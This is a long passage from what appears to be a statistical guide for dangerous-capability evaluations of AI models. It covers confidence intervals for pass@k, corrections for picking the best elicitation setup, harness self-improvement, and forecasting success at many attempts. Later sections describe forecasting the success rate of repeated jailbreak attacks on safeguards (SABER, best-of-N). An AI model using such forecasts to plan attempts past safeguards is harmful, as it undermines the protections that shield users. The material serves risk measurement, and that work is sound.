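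The subsample size b needs to be well above k and well below n. If b equals k, each subsample contains a single group, so every recomputed estimate is 0 or 1. If b is close to n, the subsamples overlap so much that their estimates vary too little. For an average, subsampling without replacement shrinks the variance by a factor of 1 − b/n, so with b = n/2 the interval is about 29% too narrow. Bickel and colleagues saw this effect for the square root of an average. With 50 observations and resamples of 16, their 90% intervals covered the true value 82% of the time without replacement and 88% with replacement.

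Suppose a model succeeds in 20 of 400 attempts at one task. The unbiased estimate of pass@10 is 40%.

| Method | 95% interval for pass@10 |
|---|---|
| Subsampling, b = 20 | 30% to 50% |
| Subsampling, b = 60 | 30% to 56% |
| Subsampling, b = 100 | 29% to 51% |
| Subsampling, b = 200 | 32% to 50% |
| Exact binomial | 27% to 55% |

The subsampling intervals are reasonable but irregular. With b = 20, most subsamples contain zero, one or two successes, so the recomputed estimates jump between 0%, 50% and 76%. The exact interval avoids this problem and needs neither a resample size nor a convergence rate, so there is no reason to prefer subsampling even with 400 attempts.

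Subsampling is more useful for the expected best score among k graded attempts, which is also an average over groups of k. The binomial formula does not apply to this target, and fine-grained scores make the recomputed estimates much smoother. Drawing without replacement is slightly better for both targets, because drawing the same attempt more than once moves the estimates toward the biased plug-in formula's.

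### Resampling whole tasks

For a claim about new tasks, the evaluator again resamples whole tasks, keeping each task's attempts together, so n is the number of tasks.

If the result is average pass@k over many tasks, the ordinary bootstrap works, and smaller resamples only add noise. When successes are rare, they can also make the interval worse. In the earlier example with 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks and one success in total, average pass@10 was 2.5%, and the ordinary bootstrap gave an interval from 0 to 7.5%. With subsamples of five tasks, three quarters of the recomputed averages are 0 and the rest are 10%. The resulting interval runs from −1.3% to 3.8%, so its upper end is half as high as before.

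Smaller resamples work better for a maximum over tasks, such as the length of the hardest task a model can solve. But a typical suite has a few dozen tasks, and a subsample of five or six gives little information about the hardest tasks in a wider population. Evaluators also choose tasks by hand, so nobody knows how quickly such a maximum would converge.

If the claim concerns only the tasks in the suite, the evaluator should instead subsample attempts separately within each task.

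### No resampling scheme repairs an all-fail record

When every attempt fails, subsampling and the m-out-of-n bootstrap give the same interval as the ordinary bootstrap, [0, 0], at any resample size. Every resample gives a pass@k estimate of zero, as does the full log, so the differences between them are zero and stay zero when multiplied by the convergence rate.

Romano and Shaikh use the same kind of record to show how low the ordinary bootstrap's coverage can fall. For any number of attempts, there is a success rate so close to 0 or 1 that every attempt almost certainly has the same outcome. The bootstrap interval is then a single point, 0 or 1, which is not the true rate. For example, a model with p = 0.0005 fails 100 attempts in a row 95% of the time, so the interval covers p at most 5% of the time. Coverage approaches zero as p gets closer to zero. The same argument applies to subsampling,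 so the exact bound is still needed when every attempt fails.

Romano and Shaikh also show that the bootstrap's coverage recovers in large samples if p is at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1. This does not help an evaluator show that a capability is absent, because they cannot assume that p is well above 0 while trying to show that it is close to 0.

### Rare successes, tied scores and small logs

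A few successes do not solve the problem. Andrews and Guggenberger (2005), in *The Limit of Finite Sample Size and a Problem with Subsampling*, study statistics whose limiting distribution changes abruptly at some value of an unknown parameter. When the parameter is near that value, a small subsample behaves as if it were closer to it than the full sample does. The resulting interval can be too narrow, and more data may not help, because for every sample size the method may fail at some parameter value.

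Rare successes create a similar mismatch. If a model succeeds in 3 of 1,000 attempts, its estimated pass@10 is 3.0%. With b = 50, about 86% of subsamples contain no successes and so give an estimate of zero. Subsampling puts the upper end of the interval too low, at 3.6% compared with 8.4% for the exact interval, even though 1,000 attempts is a large evaluation by current standards.

Andrews and Guggenberger propose a hybrid test that uses the larger of the subsampling cutoff and a standard fixed cutoff. This reduces the error and sometimes eliminates it. They also propose corrections based on the worst case over all parameter values, but these are sometimes too hard to compute. For pass-or-fail results, the exact binomial interval already guarantees coverage for every p. The failure can also occur after an analyst has used the data to choose between models or, by the same logic, between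 nearly tied elicitation setups. Andrews and Guggenberger (2009) found that the worst-case coverage of subsampling intervals fell to zero in one model-selection problem (*Incorrect asymptotic size of subsampling procedures based on post-consistent model selection estimators*).

Subsampling can give too low an upper bound when many attempts tie for the highest graded score. If 30 of 100 attempts stop at step 14 and none gets further, 98% of subsamples of ten include at least one of those 30. The 5th percentile of the subsample maxima is then 14, and so is the upper bound. Step 14 may be the furthest the model can get, or the model may be able to get past it once in 500 attempts. It is impossible to tell which from the scores alone, but reading the transcripts might help, for example by showing whether the model tries different approaches at that step.

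Small logs are the most common limitation in practice. On task C of the hypothetical log, the best of ten attempts reached step 14 of 20. With b = 3 and a rate of n, the 95% upper bound is 16.4 steps. This improves on the ordinary percentile interval, which ended at 14, but the bound depends on b and the rate, and ten scores are too few to determine either. Changing b to 2 or 5 gives a bound of 15.8 or 17.5, and changing the rate to √n gives 18.4. Even for uniform scores with the correct rate, the bound for ten attempts and b = 3 has only 73% coverage.

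### When to use these methods instead of exact ones

For pass-or-fail attempts at a single task, the exact binomial interval is better at every sample size. For an average over many tasks, the t interval or the ordinary bootstrap is simpler and usually more accurate. Lourie and colleagues' bands for best-of-k curves keep their stated coverage without requiring a resample size or a convergence rate, so they are a safer first choice for graded attempts at one task.

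Subsampling is worth using when the statistic is too complicated for any of these, such as the expected best score after a nonlinear adjustment for cost. The log should contain at least several hundred independent attempts, and b should be at least several times k and at most about a tenth of n. For k = 5, an evaluator could use b = 40 and n = 400. The scores should have few ties near the top, and the interval should be similar at several values of b.

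Another option is to replace the ceiling with a high percentile of the scores, such as the 95th. Bickel and Sakov apply their rule to high percentiles, and *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators* (Banerjee and Chakrabarty, 2025) proves that for a fixed percentile the error of the m-out-of-n approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The result requires a smooth score distribution without extremely heavy tails. The tail condition could matter for an unbounded measure such as time to success, but not for a score with a maximum. The 95th percentile is also easier to interpret than a ceiling, because an attacker with 20 independent tries has a 64% chance of exceeding it at least once.

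## The best of several elicitation setups

The methods so far assume a single elicitation setup. In practice, evaluators often try several prompts, scaffolds and token budgets and report the setup with the highest success rate. That rate tends to overstate how well the chosen setup works, because a setup can come first partly by luck. It may also understate what the model can do, because an attacker may find a better setup that the evaluator never tried. Extra attempts with the same setups reduce the overstatement but not the understatement.

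### How luck inflates the winner

Suppose ten setups all have a true success rate of 20%, and the evaluator makes 50 attempts with each. The highest of the ten observed rates will be about 29% on average. It would be 35% with 100 setups, or 23% with ten setups and 500 attempts each. The error carries over to pass@k. A success rate of 29% implies a pass@5 of 82%, but the true value is 67%.

An ordinary confidence interval for the winning setup does not account for the selection. If the evaluator computes an exact 95% lower bound as though that setup had been the only one tested, the bound lies above the true rate of 20% in 27% of evaluations instead of at most 5%.

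The simplest remedy is to run the chosen setup again and report only the new attempts. Because the setup was chosen before the new attempts were run, the exact binomial interval applies to them without correction. If the chosen setup succeeded in 16 of its first 50 attempts and then in 11 of 50 new ones, the evaluator should report 22%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 36%. The extra attempts make the evaluation in this example a tenth larger. Pooling both batches into 27 successes out of 100 would bring back half of the overstatement.

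An evaluator who cannot run new attempts can use simultaneous bounds, which hold for all the setups and therefore for whichever one scores highest. A Bonferroni correction for the number of setups gives such bounds. For 16 successes in 50 attempts, the lower bound on the success rate falls from 21% to 16% if the evaluator tried ten setups, and to 13% if they tried 100. The bound falls slowly as the number of setups grows, so trying many setups reduces precision only a little.

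A claim that the model lacks a capability needs no such correction if the evaluator fixed the list of setups in advance, for the same reason that a joint claim about ten capabilities needs none. The largest of the ten setups' 95% upper bounds is a valid upper bound on the highest true success rate among them. If each setup had 50 attempts and the highest-scoring one succeeded 16 times, that bound is 44%.

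### Nearly tied setups

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies the same problem in randomized experiments, where a company tests several options and adopts the best performer. It distinguishes three quantities that people tend to confuse. Suppose setup A has a true rate of 30% and setup B has 25%, but B wins with an observed rate of 34%. The observed rate overstates B's true rate by 9 points and the best true rate by 4 points. The 5-point difference is the regret, or how much worse the chosen setup is than the best one. The 9-point error is the relevant one for a claim about the setup the evaluator demonstrated, but the 4-point error matters more if attackers could work out which setup is better.

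Standard intervals fail for the maximum of several averages when the setups are nearly tied. If one setup is clearly better, it wins almost every time, so the maximum behaves like that setup's own average and has a roughly normal error. If two setups are exactly tied, the winner is whichever was luckier. The scaled error then approaches the larger of two normal variables, which is not normal and is above zero on average. With n attempts per setup and standard deviations σ1 and σ2 for single attempts, the average overstatement at a tie is approximately

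√((σ1² + σ2²) / (2πn)).

For two setups with success rates of 20% and 50 attempts each, this is 3.2 points. Halving it takes four times as many attempts.

The delta method fails when two setups have equal true rates because the maximum of the rates has no well-defined slope there. Away from a tie, the maximum depends only on the better setup's rate. At a tie, the dependence switches abruptly from one setup to the other, which puts a kink in the maximum. The ordinary bootstrap fails for a related reason. It treats the observed rates as the true ones, and observed rates usually differ even when the true rates are equal, so it simulates setups that are further apart than the real ones.

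Exact ties are rare, but small gaps cause much the same problem. With 50 attempts per setup and rates near 20%, the difference between two observed rates has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so setups with true rates of 20% and 24% are effectively tied.

Berman and colleagues compare the main corrections, each of which has a cost.

| Correction | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sample splitting | Choose with half the data, estimate with the other half | Wider interval and more wrong choices |
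| Cross-fitting | Split, then swap the halves and average | Interval can be too narrow in small samples |
| m-out-of-n bootstrap | Estimate the overstatement from small resamples | Result depends on m, and a small m overcorrects |
| Conditional interval | Allow for the fact that this setup won | Can be infinitely long near a tie |
| Hybrid interval | Cap the conditional interval with a simultaneous one | Often too wide, but can be too narrow for small pass-or-fail samples |
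| Shrinkage | Pull every rate toward the overall average | Underestimates a setup that is truly much better |
| Empirical likelihood | Test for a tie, then choose the matching cutoff | No uniform guarantee close to a tie |

Splitting the attempts between choosing a setup and estimating its success rate makes an evaluator more likely to choose the worse setup, because fewer attempts inform the choice. Suppose two setups have true success rates of 20% and 28%, and each gets 50 attempts. An evaluator who uses every attempt to choose picks the worse setup about 17% of the time, and one who uses half of them does so about 25% of the time. But splitting requires no extra attempts, unlike running a fresh batch.

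Berman and colleagues found no correction that was best for every purpose. When success rates differed as much as 20% and 56%, leaving the winner's rate uncorrected worked best. For pass-or-fail outcomes, empirical likelihood had coverage closest to 95%, and they recommend it as the safer default. But their pass-or-fail simulations used base rates of 10% or more, so it is unclear how the method performs when successes are rare. The exact bounds with a Bonferroni correction do not have that problem. Shrinkage is a poor choice for dangerous capabilities because it is most misleading when only one setup elicits an ability.

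Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect on language models by tuning prompts for 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, using two tuning methods. On average, the winning prompt's score exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and the tuning method. With the smallest search budget, the excess reached 5.2 points in one combination.

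Their reference value, however, is a weighted average over all the prompts on the shortlist, not the winner's true accuracy, and a prompt that is 10 points more accurate than another gets only 11% more weight. Part of the measured excess is therefore a real difference between the best prompt and a typical one. Zhang and colleagues' proposed correction estimates the same weighted average from repeated splits of the questions. An attacker would use the best prompt, so this correction would understate the risk. Weights that favor the top scorers more strongly would bring the target closer to the best prompt but make the interval less reliable. When Zhang and colleagues simulated near ties, always choosing the top scorer reduced coverage to 89.8%, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for the smoother weights.

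### Tuning repeatedly on the same tasks

These corrections assume a fixed list of setups. That assumption fails when an evaluator reads the failed transcripts, edits the scaffold and reruns the same tasks, because each new setup depends on the earlier results. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in AI agents that improve themselves by testing changes on a fixed benchmark. It identifies three sources of false improvement: picking the luckiest of several candidates in a round, testing over many rounds, and fitting later candidates to the quirks of tasks the agent has already used. Ordinary multiple-comparison corrections handle the first two but not the third.

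In one experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies land by its forest cover. After each of 200 rounds, the search kept the best change if it raised the score on the same 2,000 examples. About a fifth of the accepted changes did not improve performance on 50,000 examples not used in the search. The search still raised the program's score on those unused examples by 7.0 points, and the score on the reused examples overstated this gain by only 0.4 points. The overstatement could be much larger in a dangerous capability evaluation, which may have only a few dozen tasks.

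Their remedy, REUSE, hides the scores from the search and reveals only which change, if any, it accepted. Later candidates can then depend on the reused examples only through the history of those decisions, and the number of possible histories is finite. REUSE divides the allowed 5% error among all the comparisons that any history could lead to, with larger shares for early rounds. It accepted no false improvements in 30 runs and matched the 7.0-point gain. A Bonferroni correction spread evenly over all 1,600 possible comparisons also accepted none, but gained only 2.35 points.

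Small test suites cannot supply enough evidence for REUSE. With eight candidates per round, a new setup can be accepted in the first round only if it solves at least 10 tasks that the old one fails and fails none that the old one solves. By the tenth round, after two accepted changes, the minimum rises to 29 such tasks. Most evaluators would find it more practical to tune on a separate set of development tasks, as the International Network's guide recommends.

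Under guidance from METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, evaluators can still fix spurious failures on the test tasks, such as those caused by a broken tool, but should leave real ones uncorrected. Fresh attempts at the development tasks would remove the effect of luck in individual attempts, but not the advantage of a setup fitted to those tasks.

That advantage can account for the whole gain. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, let models repeatedly rewrite their own harness (scaffold) on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. On 34 other tasks, three models averaged a 63.2% success rate both before and after the rewriting. A gain of several points could go undetected with so few tasks, but *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) also reports that gains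 in earlier studies shrank markedly or vanished on new tasks.

Wang and colleagues point out that apparent gains from trying more setups can also come from making more attempts. When they tuned and tested on the same tasks, five rounds of rewriting the harness solved an average of 79.0% of tasks at least once. The original harness solved 67.6% with a single attempt, but 82.0% with five independent attempts. Before crediting a gain to a better setup, an evaluator should check what the same number of attempts would have achieved with the original one.

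### The best score against search effort

Correcting the winning setup's rate does not show how much a longer search would have improved the result. An evaluator can estimate this by treating setups as random draws from a defined search space, such as a set of prompts, a choice of tools and a range of token budgets. Lourie and colleagues developed their confidence bands for this kind of search.

Let F(y) be the probability that a random setup scores y or less. The best of k independent setups scores y or less only if all k do, which has probability F(y)^k. Suppose the evaluator has a lower bound L(y) and an upper bound U(y) that contain F(y) at every score simultaneously, with 95% confidence. Raising everything to the power k preserves the order, so

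L(y)^k ≤ F(y)^k ≤ U(y)^k.

The median best score of k setups is the score y at which F(y)^k reaches one half, or equivalently F(y) = 0.5^(1/k). For ten setups, F(y) is 0.933, so the median best score is the 93.3rd percentile of single-setup scores. U reaches that level at a lower score than L does, so U gives the lower limit for the median best score and L gives the upper limit. Because the bounds on F hold at every score at once, the resulting band holds for every k at once.

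The width of the band depends on how the evaluator bounds F. Lourie and colleagues compare three methods.

- **Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW)** bands add and subtract the same amount everywhere, √(ln(2/α)/(2n)), where 1 − α is the confidence level and n the number of setups tried. They have a simple formula but are slightly too wide in finite samples.
- **Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS)** bands also have constant width but use the exact distribution of the largest error, which makes them a little narrower.
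- **Learned-Miller–DeStefano (LD)** bands vary in width. They use the fact that F at the i-th lowest of n scores follows a Beta(i, n + 1 − i) distribution, which has little spread near the top.

A maximum depends mostly on the top of the distribution. With 48 setups and 80% confidence, the DKW margin is 0.155, so the lower bound on F never rises above 0.845. The median best of five is where F reaches 0.871, so the band gives no useful upper limit beyond k = 4. The same is true of KS bands. With LD bands, Lourie and colleagues needed about 6.25 × k tries to bound the median best of up to k tries at 80% confidence in their data. At that ratio, 48 setups are enough for k up to about seven.

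The paper tests the LD bands on simulated searches based on 1,024 real tries for each of two language models. The bands contained the true curve as often as they should, whereas bootstrap bands fail badly for large k. It recommends plotting the median instead of the mean, because the mean has no upper limit unless the score itself has one, and even then its bands narrow more slowly.

An evaluator who cares about only one value of k can use a simpler interval. For k = 10, the median best of ten is the 93.3rd percentile of the distribution of single-setup scores, because 0.933^10 is about 0.5. With 50 setups, the number of scores above that percentile is binomial, with a 3.1% chance of being zero and a 4.8% chance of being seven or more. The median best of ten therefore lies between the seventh-highest and the highest of the 50 scores with 92% confidence.

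The highest of n scores falls below the median best of k with probability 0.5^(n/k), so using it as an upper limit for that median with 95% confidence requires n to be at least 4.3 times k. But half of all searches do better than the median, and to bound the level that only one search in ten would exceed with the same confidence, the evaluator needs about 28 times k setups.

These bands are harder to use in dangerous capability evaluations, mainly because F describes measured scores, which include the luck of individual attempts. In the example of ten equally good setups, the curve of average best scores rises from 20% to 29% through luck alone. Each setup therefore needs enough attempts to make luck small compared with the real differences between setups, and the best-scoring setup still needs a fresh run. Success rates from 50 attempts also produce many ties, but the exact guarantee for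 LD bands requires a continuous score. KS bands remain valid with ties but may be wider than necessary.

The third difficulty is that engineers' tries are not independent, because engineers usually build on whatever worked last rather than choosing setups at random. One solution is to treat a whole team's effort as a single try. The best result from five independent teams of similar skill would exceed the median result for all such teams 97% of the time, but few evaluations use even two teams.

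### Setups outside the search space

An uncertainty band covers only the range of setups the evaluator sampled from. If every setup had a limit of 2.5 million tokens, even a thousand samples would provide no direct evidence about performance at 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, shows that for the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task they could complete with 80% reliability from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours of human expert time. About 8% of the institute's narrower cyber tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more.

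A token limit can also distort comparisons between models. AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens, and that the estimated trend in cyber capability over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving before reaching its usual token limit. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, so the cyber results may not apply to tasks with little feedback.

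Changes to the scaffold can matter as much. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on SWE-Bench Verified, a software test, with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office tasks, the five best models scored within 10 points of each other with full scaffolding, and scaffolding made a much larger difference than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues' evolved harnesses gained nothing on new command-line tasks, but on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 when it could rewrite its memory, skills and tools during each game, compared with 43.3 with a fixed harness and the same budget. Those changes were specific to each game, but an attacker with one target doesn't need a setup that works elsewhere.

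Such gains can take little compute. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, improved an agent's performance on a set of hacking challenges by more than 40% relative to the baseline, using eight hours of computing on one high-end chip or the equivalent. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, compares the gains from elicitation techniques to those from a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute. Evaluators can't use any of these figures to correct their own results, because the gains range from nothing to more than a doubling of the score and depend on the task, the model and how good the original setup was.

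A flat curve does not prove that the search has reached the model's limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a plateau may come from the evaluation protocol instead of the model. For example, an agent may gain nothing from a larger token budget until it can save its notes. A rising curve is easier to interpret because it shows that the reported score is only a lower bound.

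To claim that a capability is absent, an evaluator therefore has to argue that attackers would not find a much better setup. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* describes this as substituting a red team for the users whom the evaluator cannot test. This works only if the red team is at least as good at elicitation as those users, which depends on skill, time and access as well as on the number of setups tried. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its study of task lengths and less on the others, and it treats the results as lower bounds. An evaluator who states an upper bound should say which attackers it covers, for example those who cannot fine-tune the model and can use at most 50 million tokens per attempt.

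## Forecasting success at more attempts than were run

Attackers can often make more attempts than evaluators can. The unbiased estimator of success within k attempts works only up to k = n, where n is the number of attempts run, so any figure for a larger k is an extrapolation. Its uncertainty interval depends mainly on what the evaluator assumes about tasks that the model has rarely or never solved.

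### What the counts show without a model

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of 100 tasks and leaves 40 tasks unsolved. Even if we ignore sampling error, pass@1000 could be anywhere from 60% to 99.99%. It is 60% if the 40 unsolved tasks are impossible for the model. It is 99.99% if every task has the same 0.9% chance of success per attempt, because each task then has a 40% chance of remaining unsolved after 100 attempts but only a 0.01% chance after 1,000.

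Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, derive this range in general. If R(n) is the average chance that n attempts at a task all fail, then for any k above n

R(n)^(k/n) ≤ R(k) ≤ R(n).

To include sampling error, the evaluator computes an exact binomial interval for the share of unsolved tasks. In this example, the interval is 30% to 50%. Raising the lower end to the power k/n and keeping the upper end unchanged gives an interval for R(k). The resulting interval for pass@1000 on new tasks of the same kind is 50% to 99.999%, with at least 95% coverage.

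This interval uses only the number of unsolved tasks, but the full list of success counts contains more information. For example, if the model solved some tasks dozens of times, p can't be 0.9% on every task. But different spreads of p can produce the same counts. Suppose p is 21% on half the tasks and 79% on the other half. In three attempts, the model would get zero, one, two and three successes equally often, just as it would if p were spread evenly between 0 and 1. After 100 attempts, about 1% of tasks would remain unsolved with the even spread, and practically none with the two-value split.

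Singh and Singh prove that this ambiguity exists at every n. Success counts from n attempts per task determine only the averages of p, p², ..., p^n, while pass@k for a larger k also depends on higher powers. Adding tasks makes the estimates of the first n averages more precise, but determining the higher ones requires more attempts per task.

They measured the remaining ambiguity on a public dataset of 10,000 attempts per task by two of Meta's Llama 3 models. The table shows what an evaluator could conclude about failure at k = 1,000 from fewer attempts, if the evaluator knew the exact share of tasks with each success count.

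| Model and tasks | Failure at k = 1,000 | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, competition mathematics | 6.7% | 0.1% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| 70B, competition mathematics | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| 70B, school mathematics | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| 70B, programming contests | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

No real evaluation could achieve the encouraging figures in the last column. The ranges are so sensitive to small errors in the counts that ordinary 16-digit arithmetic was not precise enough to compute any of them for 64 attempts. With 128 real tasks and 16 attempts each, the exact interval for the first row typically runs from almost zero to 42%.

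### Small extrapolations

An evaluator can forecast slightly beyond n attempts without fitting a model. Ecologists face the same problem when they predict how many new species further trapping will find. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) gives the example of the naturalist Corbet, who trapped one specimen each of 118 species, two each of 74, three each of 44, and so on. The Good–Toulmin estimator predicts that the same amount of trapping again would find 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75 new species. When successes are rare, an evaluator can use the same sum, treating tasks as species and successes as specimens.

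For t times as much extra trapping, the estimator multiplies its terms by t, t², t³ and so on. If t is below 1, the terms shrink, and the estimator needs no assumption about how common each species is, as *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) notes. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 means t = 9. With Corbet's numbers, the first three terms would then be 1,062, −5,994 and 32,076, so the sum is useless. Smoothed versions of the estimator work at larger t. But according to *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021), the largest workable t grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, and no estimator can improve on that rate without further assumptions.

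Longer forecasts therefore require assuming a form for the distribution of p. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) describes this as common practice for binomial data, and the beta distribution as a typical choice.

### The straight-line fit on log axes

The oldest method assumes a shape for the pass@k curve itself. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that, on mathematics and programming tasks,

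−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−α),

and Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern for repeated attacks on safeguards. Plotting the logarithm of the left side against the logarithm of k gives a straight line. The evaluator estimates pass@k for every k up to n, fits the line by least squares and extends it. When failures are rare, −log(pass@k) is almost equal to the failure rate, so the line means that failures shrink by the same factor each time k is multiplied by ten.

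Kazdan and colleagues identify four faults in fits of this kind.

1. **The points are not independent.** All the estimates come from the same attempts, so an unlucky sample moves them together. They can lie close to a line even when the forecast is poor, and the regression's standard error is too small.
2. **The points are not equally precise.** For one task with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, the standard error is 1 percentage point for pass@1 and 48 points for pass@100. Least squares gives both the same weight.
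3. **The curve may not follow a power law.** Nothing guarantees a straight line on every set of tasks.
4. **A power law usually holds only for large k.** At small k, other terms can dominate.

The fourth fault can cause large errors. Suppose the failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.1. On log-log axes, a line through the points at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts a failure rate of 0.24% at k = 1,000, but the true rate is 2.6%. The prediction is too low because the first term makes up most of the failure rate at the two early points but very little of it at k = 1,000.

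In their comparison, Kazdan and colleagues describe a slightly different line, fitted to log(pass@k) itself against log k. It often predicted success rates above 100%, which they capped at 100%. The form Brown and colleagues used can never exceed 100%, so the comparison may make the original method look worse than it is.

### Why the hardest tasks set the slope

The power law is puzzling at first, because the failure rate on any single task, (1 − p)^k, shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how the average can behave differently. After k attempts, the tasks that remain unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k. The failure rate therefore depends on how many tasks have such a small p. If the density of p near zero is close to C × p^(α−1), then for large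 k

R(k) ≈ C × Γ(α) × k^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function. They also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies this shape near zero. With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts leave 40% of the failures.

Their explanation also accounts for an exception in the data from Hughes and colleagues, where failures for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law. Attackers had succeeded on every prompt within the budget, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the decline.

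A forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000 therefore depends mostly on tasks with p between about 0.001 and 0.01. The data contain little information about these tasks, because 100 attempts produce no success 90% of the time when p = 0.001 and 37% of the time when p = 0.01. Singh and Singh construct two smooth distributions that give identical counts at a chosen n but have α = 1 and α = 2, so even the slope depends partly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

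Schaeffer and colleagues propose estimating α by fitting a distribution to the observed success rates instead of fitting a line to the curve. In simulations where the data followed a known power law, this reduced the relative error in α about tenfold, which they equate to using 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts. But Kazdan and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, later found that this method gives too much weight to very hard tasks and consistently underestimates pass@k at large k.

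### The beta-binomial fit

Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the success counts directly. They assume that each task's p comes from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The probability of c successes in n attempts is then

C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. Multiplying these probabilities over all tasks gives the likelihood, and a standard optimizer finds the α and β that make it largest. The forecast is

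pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β).

The ratio is easy to compute as the product of (β + j)/(α + β + j) for j from 0 to k − 1. With α = 0.4 and β = 11.6, for example, pass@100 is 60% and pass@1000 is 83%. Fitting by likelihood works when some tasks have no successes and when the number of attempts varies between tasks, and it doesn't require fitting a line to correlated points.

To test the method, they used existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 tasks. The main tasks were programming contests, competition mathematics and attacks on harmful prompts, with three to six models on each set. They gave each forecasting method a small part of the record and compared its forecasts for k between 10 and 1,000 with the result from all 10,000 attempts per task. In the main comparison, each method had 10,000 attempts across all tasks, or about 50 to 100 per task. The beta-binomial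 forecasts, combined with extra sampling of hard tasks, were the most accurate. For some models, their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

These tests measured the accuracy of the forecasts, not the coverage of their intervals. They also could not detect success probabilities much below 1 in 10,000, and Kazdan and colleagues caution that AI companies may need forecasts for values of k several orders of magnitude larger.

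A good average can also hide a serious error on one task. When Singh and Singh fitted a beta-binomial to 64-attempt counts on school mathematics, it predicted a failure rate of 0.001% at k = 1,000. Their reference estimate was 0.21%, about 200 times higher. The evaluated model had a success rate above 20% on every task except one, where it succeeded 13 times in 10,000. A smooth beta distribution fitted to the easy tasks gave almost no probability to a success rate that low. On the other three sets in the table, the fit overstated the failure rate by 6% to 43%.

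The school mathematics error is tiny in percentage points, but it would matter much more if the outlier were the only task that tested a dangerous skill. Evaluators should therefore report results for important tasks separately as well as in the average.

### Extra attempts at hard tasks

At large k, knowing whether p is 25% or 75% on an easy task is worthless, because the model will almost certainly solve it either way. Kazdan and colleagues therefore give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the task with the fewest attempts. For a simpler estimator that plugs in observed rates, they calculate that the ideal number of attempts at a task is proportional to

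√(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)).

For k = 1,000, this is largest at p = 0.0005, and a task with p = 0.05 should get practically no attempts.

Choosing tasks this way does not distort the beta-binomial likelihood, provided each attempt is an independent draw with a fixed p and the choice depends only on earlier outcomes. But it rules out the unbiased estimator and the exact binomial interval for individual tasks, since both assume the number of attempts was fixed in advance. Even with unlimited attempts, the fit converges to the best-matching beta distribution, which may still give the wrong pass@k.

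Extra sampling of hard tasks helps most when a few tasks are very hard and the rest are easy. It helps little when most are hard, because few attempts can then be moved from easy tasks to hard ones. Kazdan and colleagues say that it was difficult to isolate the effect on their real datasets. In one simulation with 64 tasks, 256 attempts in total and p spread evenly from 0 to 1, the typical error at k = 1,000 was 0.4 percentage points with equal sampling and 0.2 with extra sampling of hard tasks. The older binned method had errors of 17 and 5 points, respectively, so most of the improvement came from the likelihood. The simulation favored that likelihood, because an even spread is itself a beta distribution.

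### SABER's anchored forecast

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the same beta-binomial fit to attacks on safeguards. Their method, SABER, adds a step that makes the forecast less dependent on the fit. For large k, the beta model makes failure proportional to k^(−α). Dividing the failure rate at k by the failure rate at n cancels the unknown constant, which leaves

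ASR@k = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/k)^α.

The forecast starts from the success rate observed at n, and the fitted model supplies only α.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful queries, using all 12 combinations of three kinds of automated attack, two target models and two automated judges. They ran 10,000 attempts per query to establish the true ASR@1000, then forecast it from 100 attempts per query drawn at random, repeating the draw five times. SABER's mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in method, which assigns a zero chance of success to any query with no success in the sample.

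The plug-in method is a weak baseline because it ignores the main difficulty in forecasting. The test also provides little evidence about models that resist most attacks, because the true ASR@1000 was at least 72% in every combination and above 97% in half of them. SABER mostly erred in the dangerous direction, forecasting too low a rate in nine of the 12 combinations and too high a rate in two.

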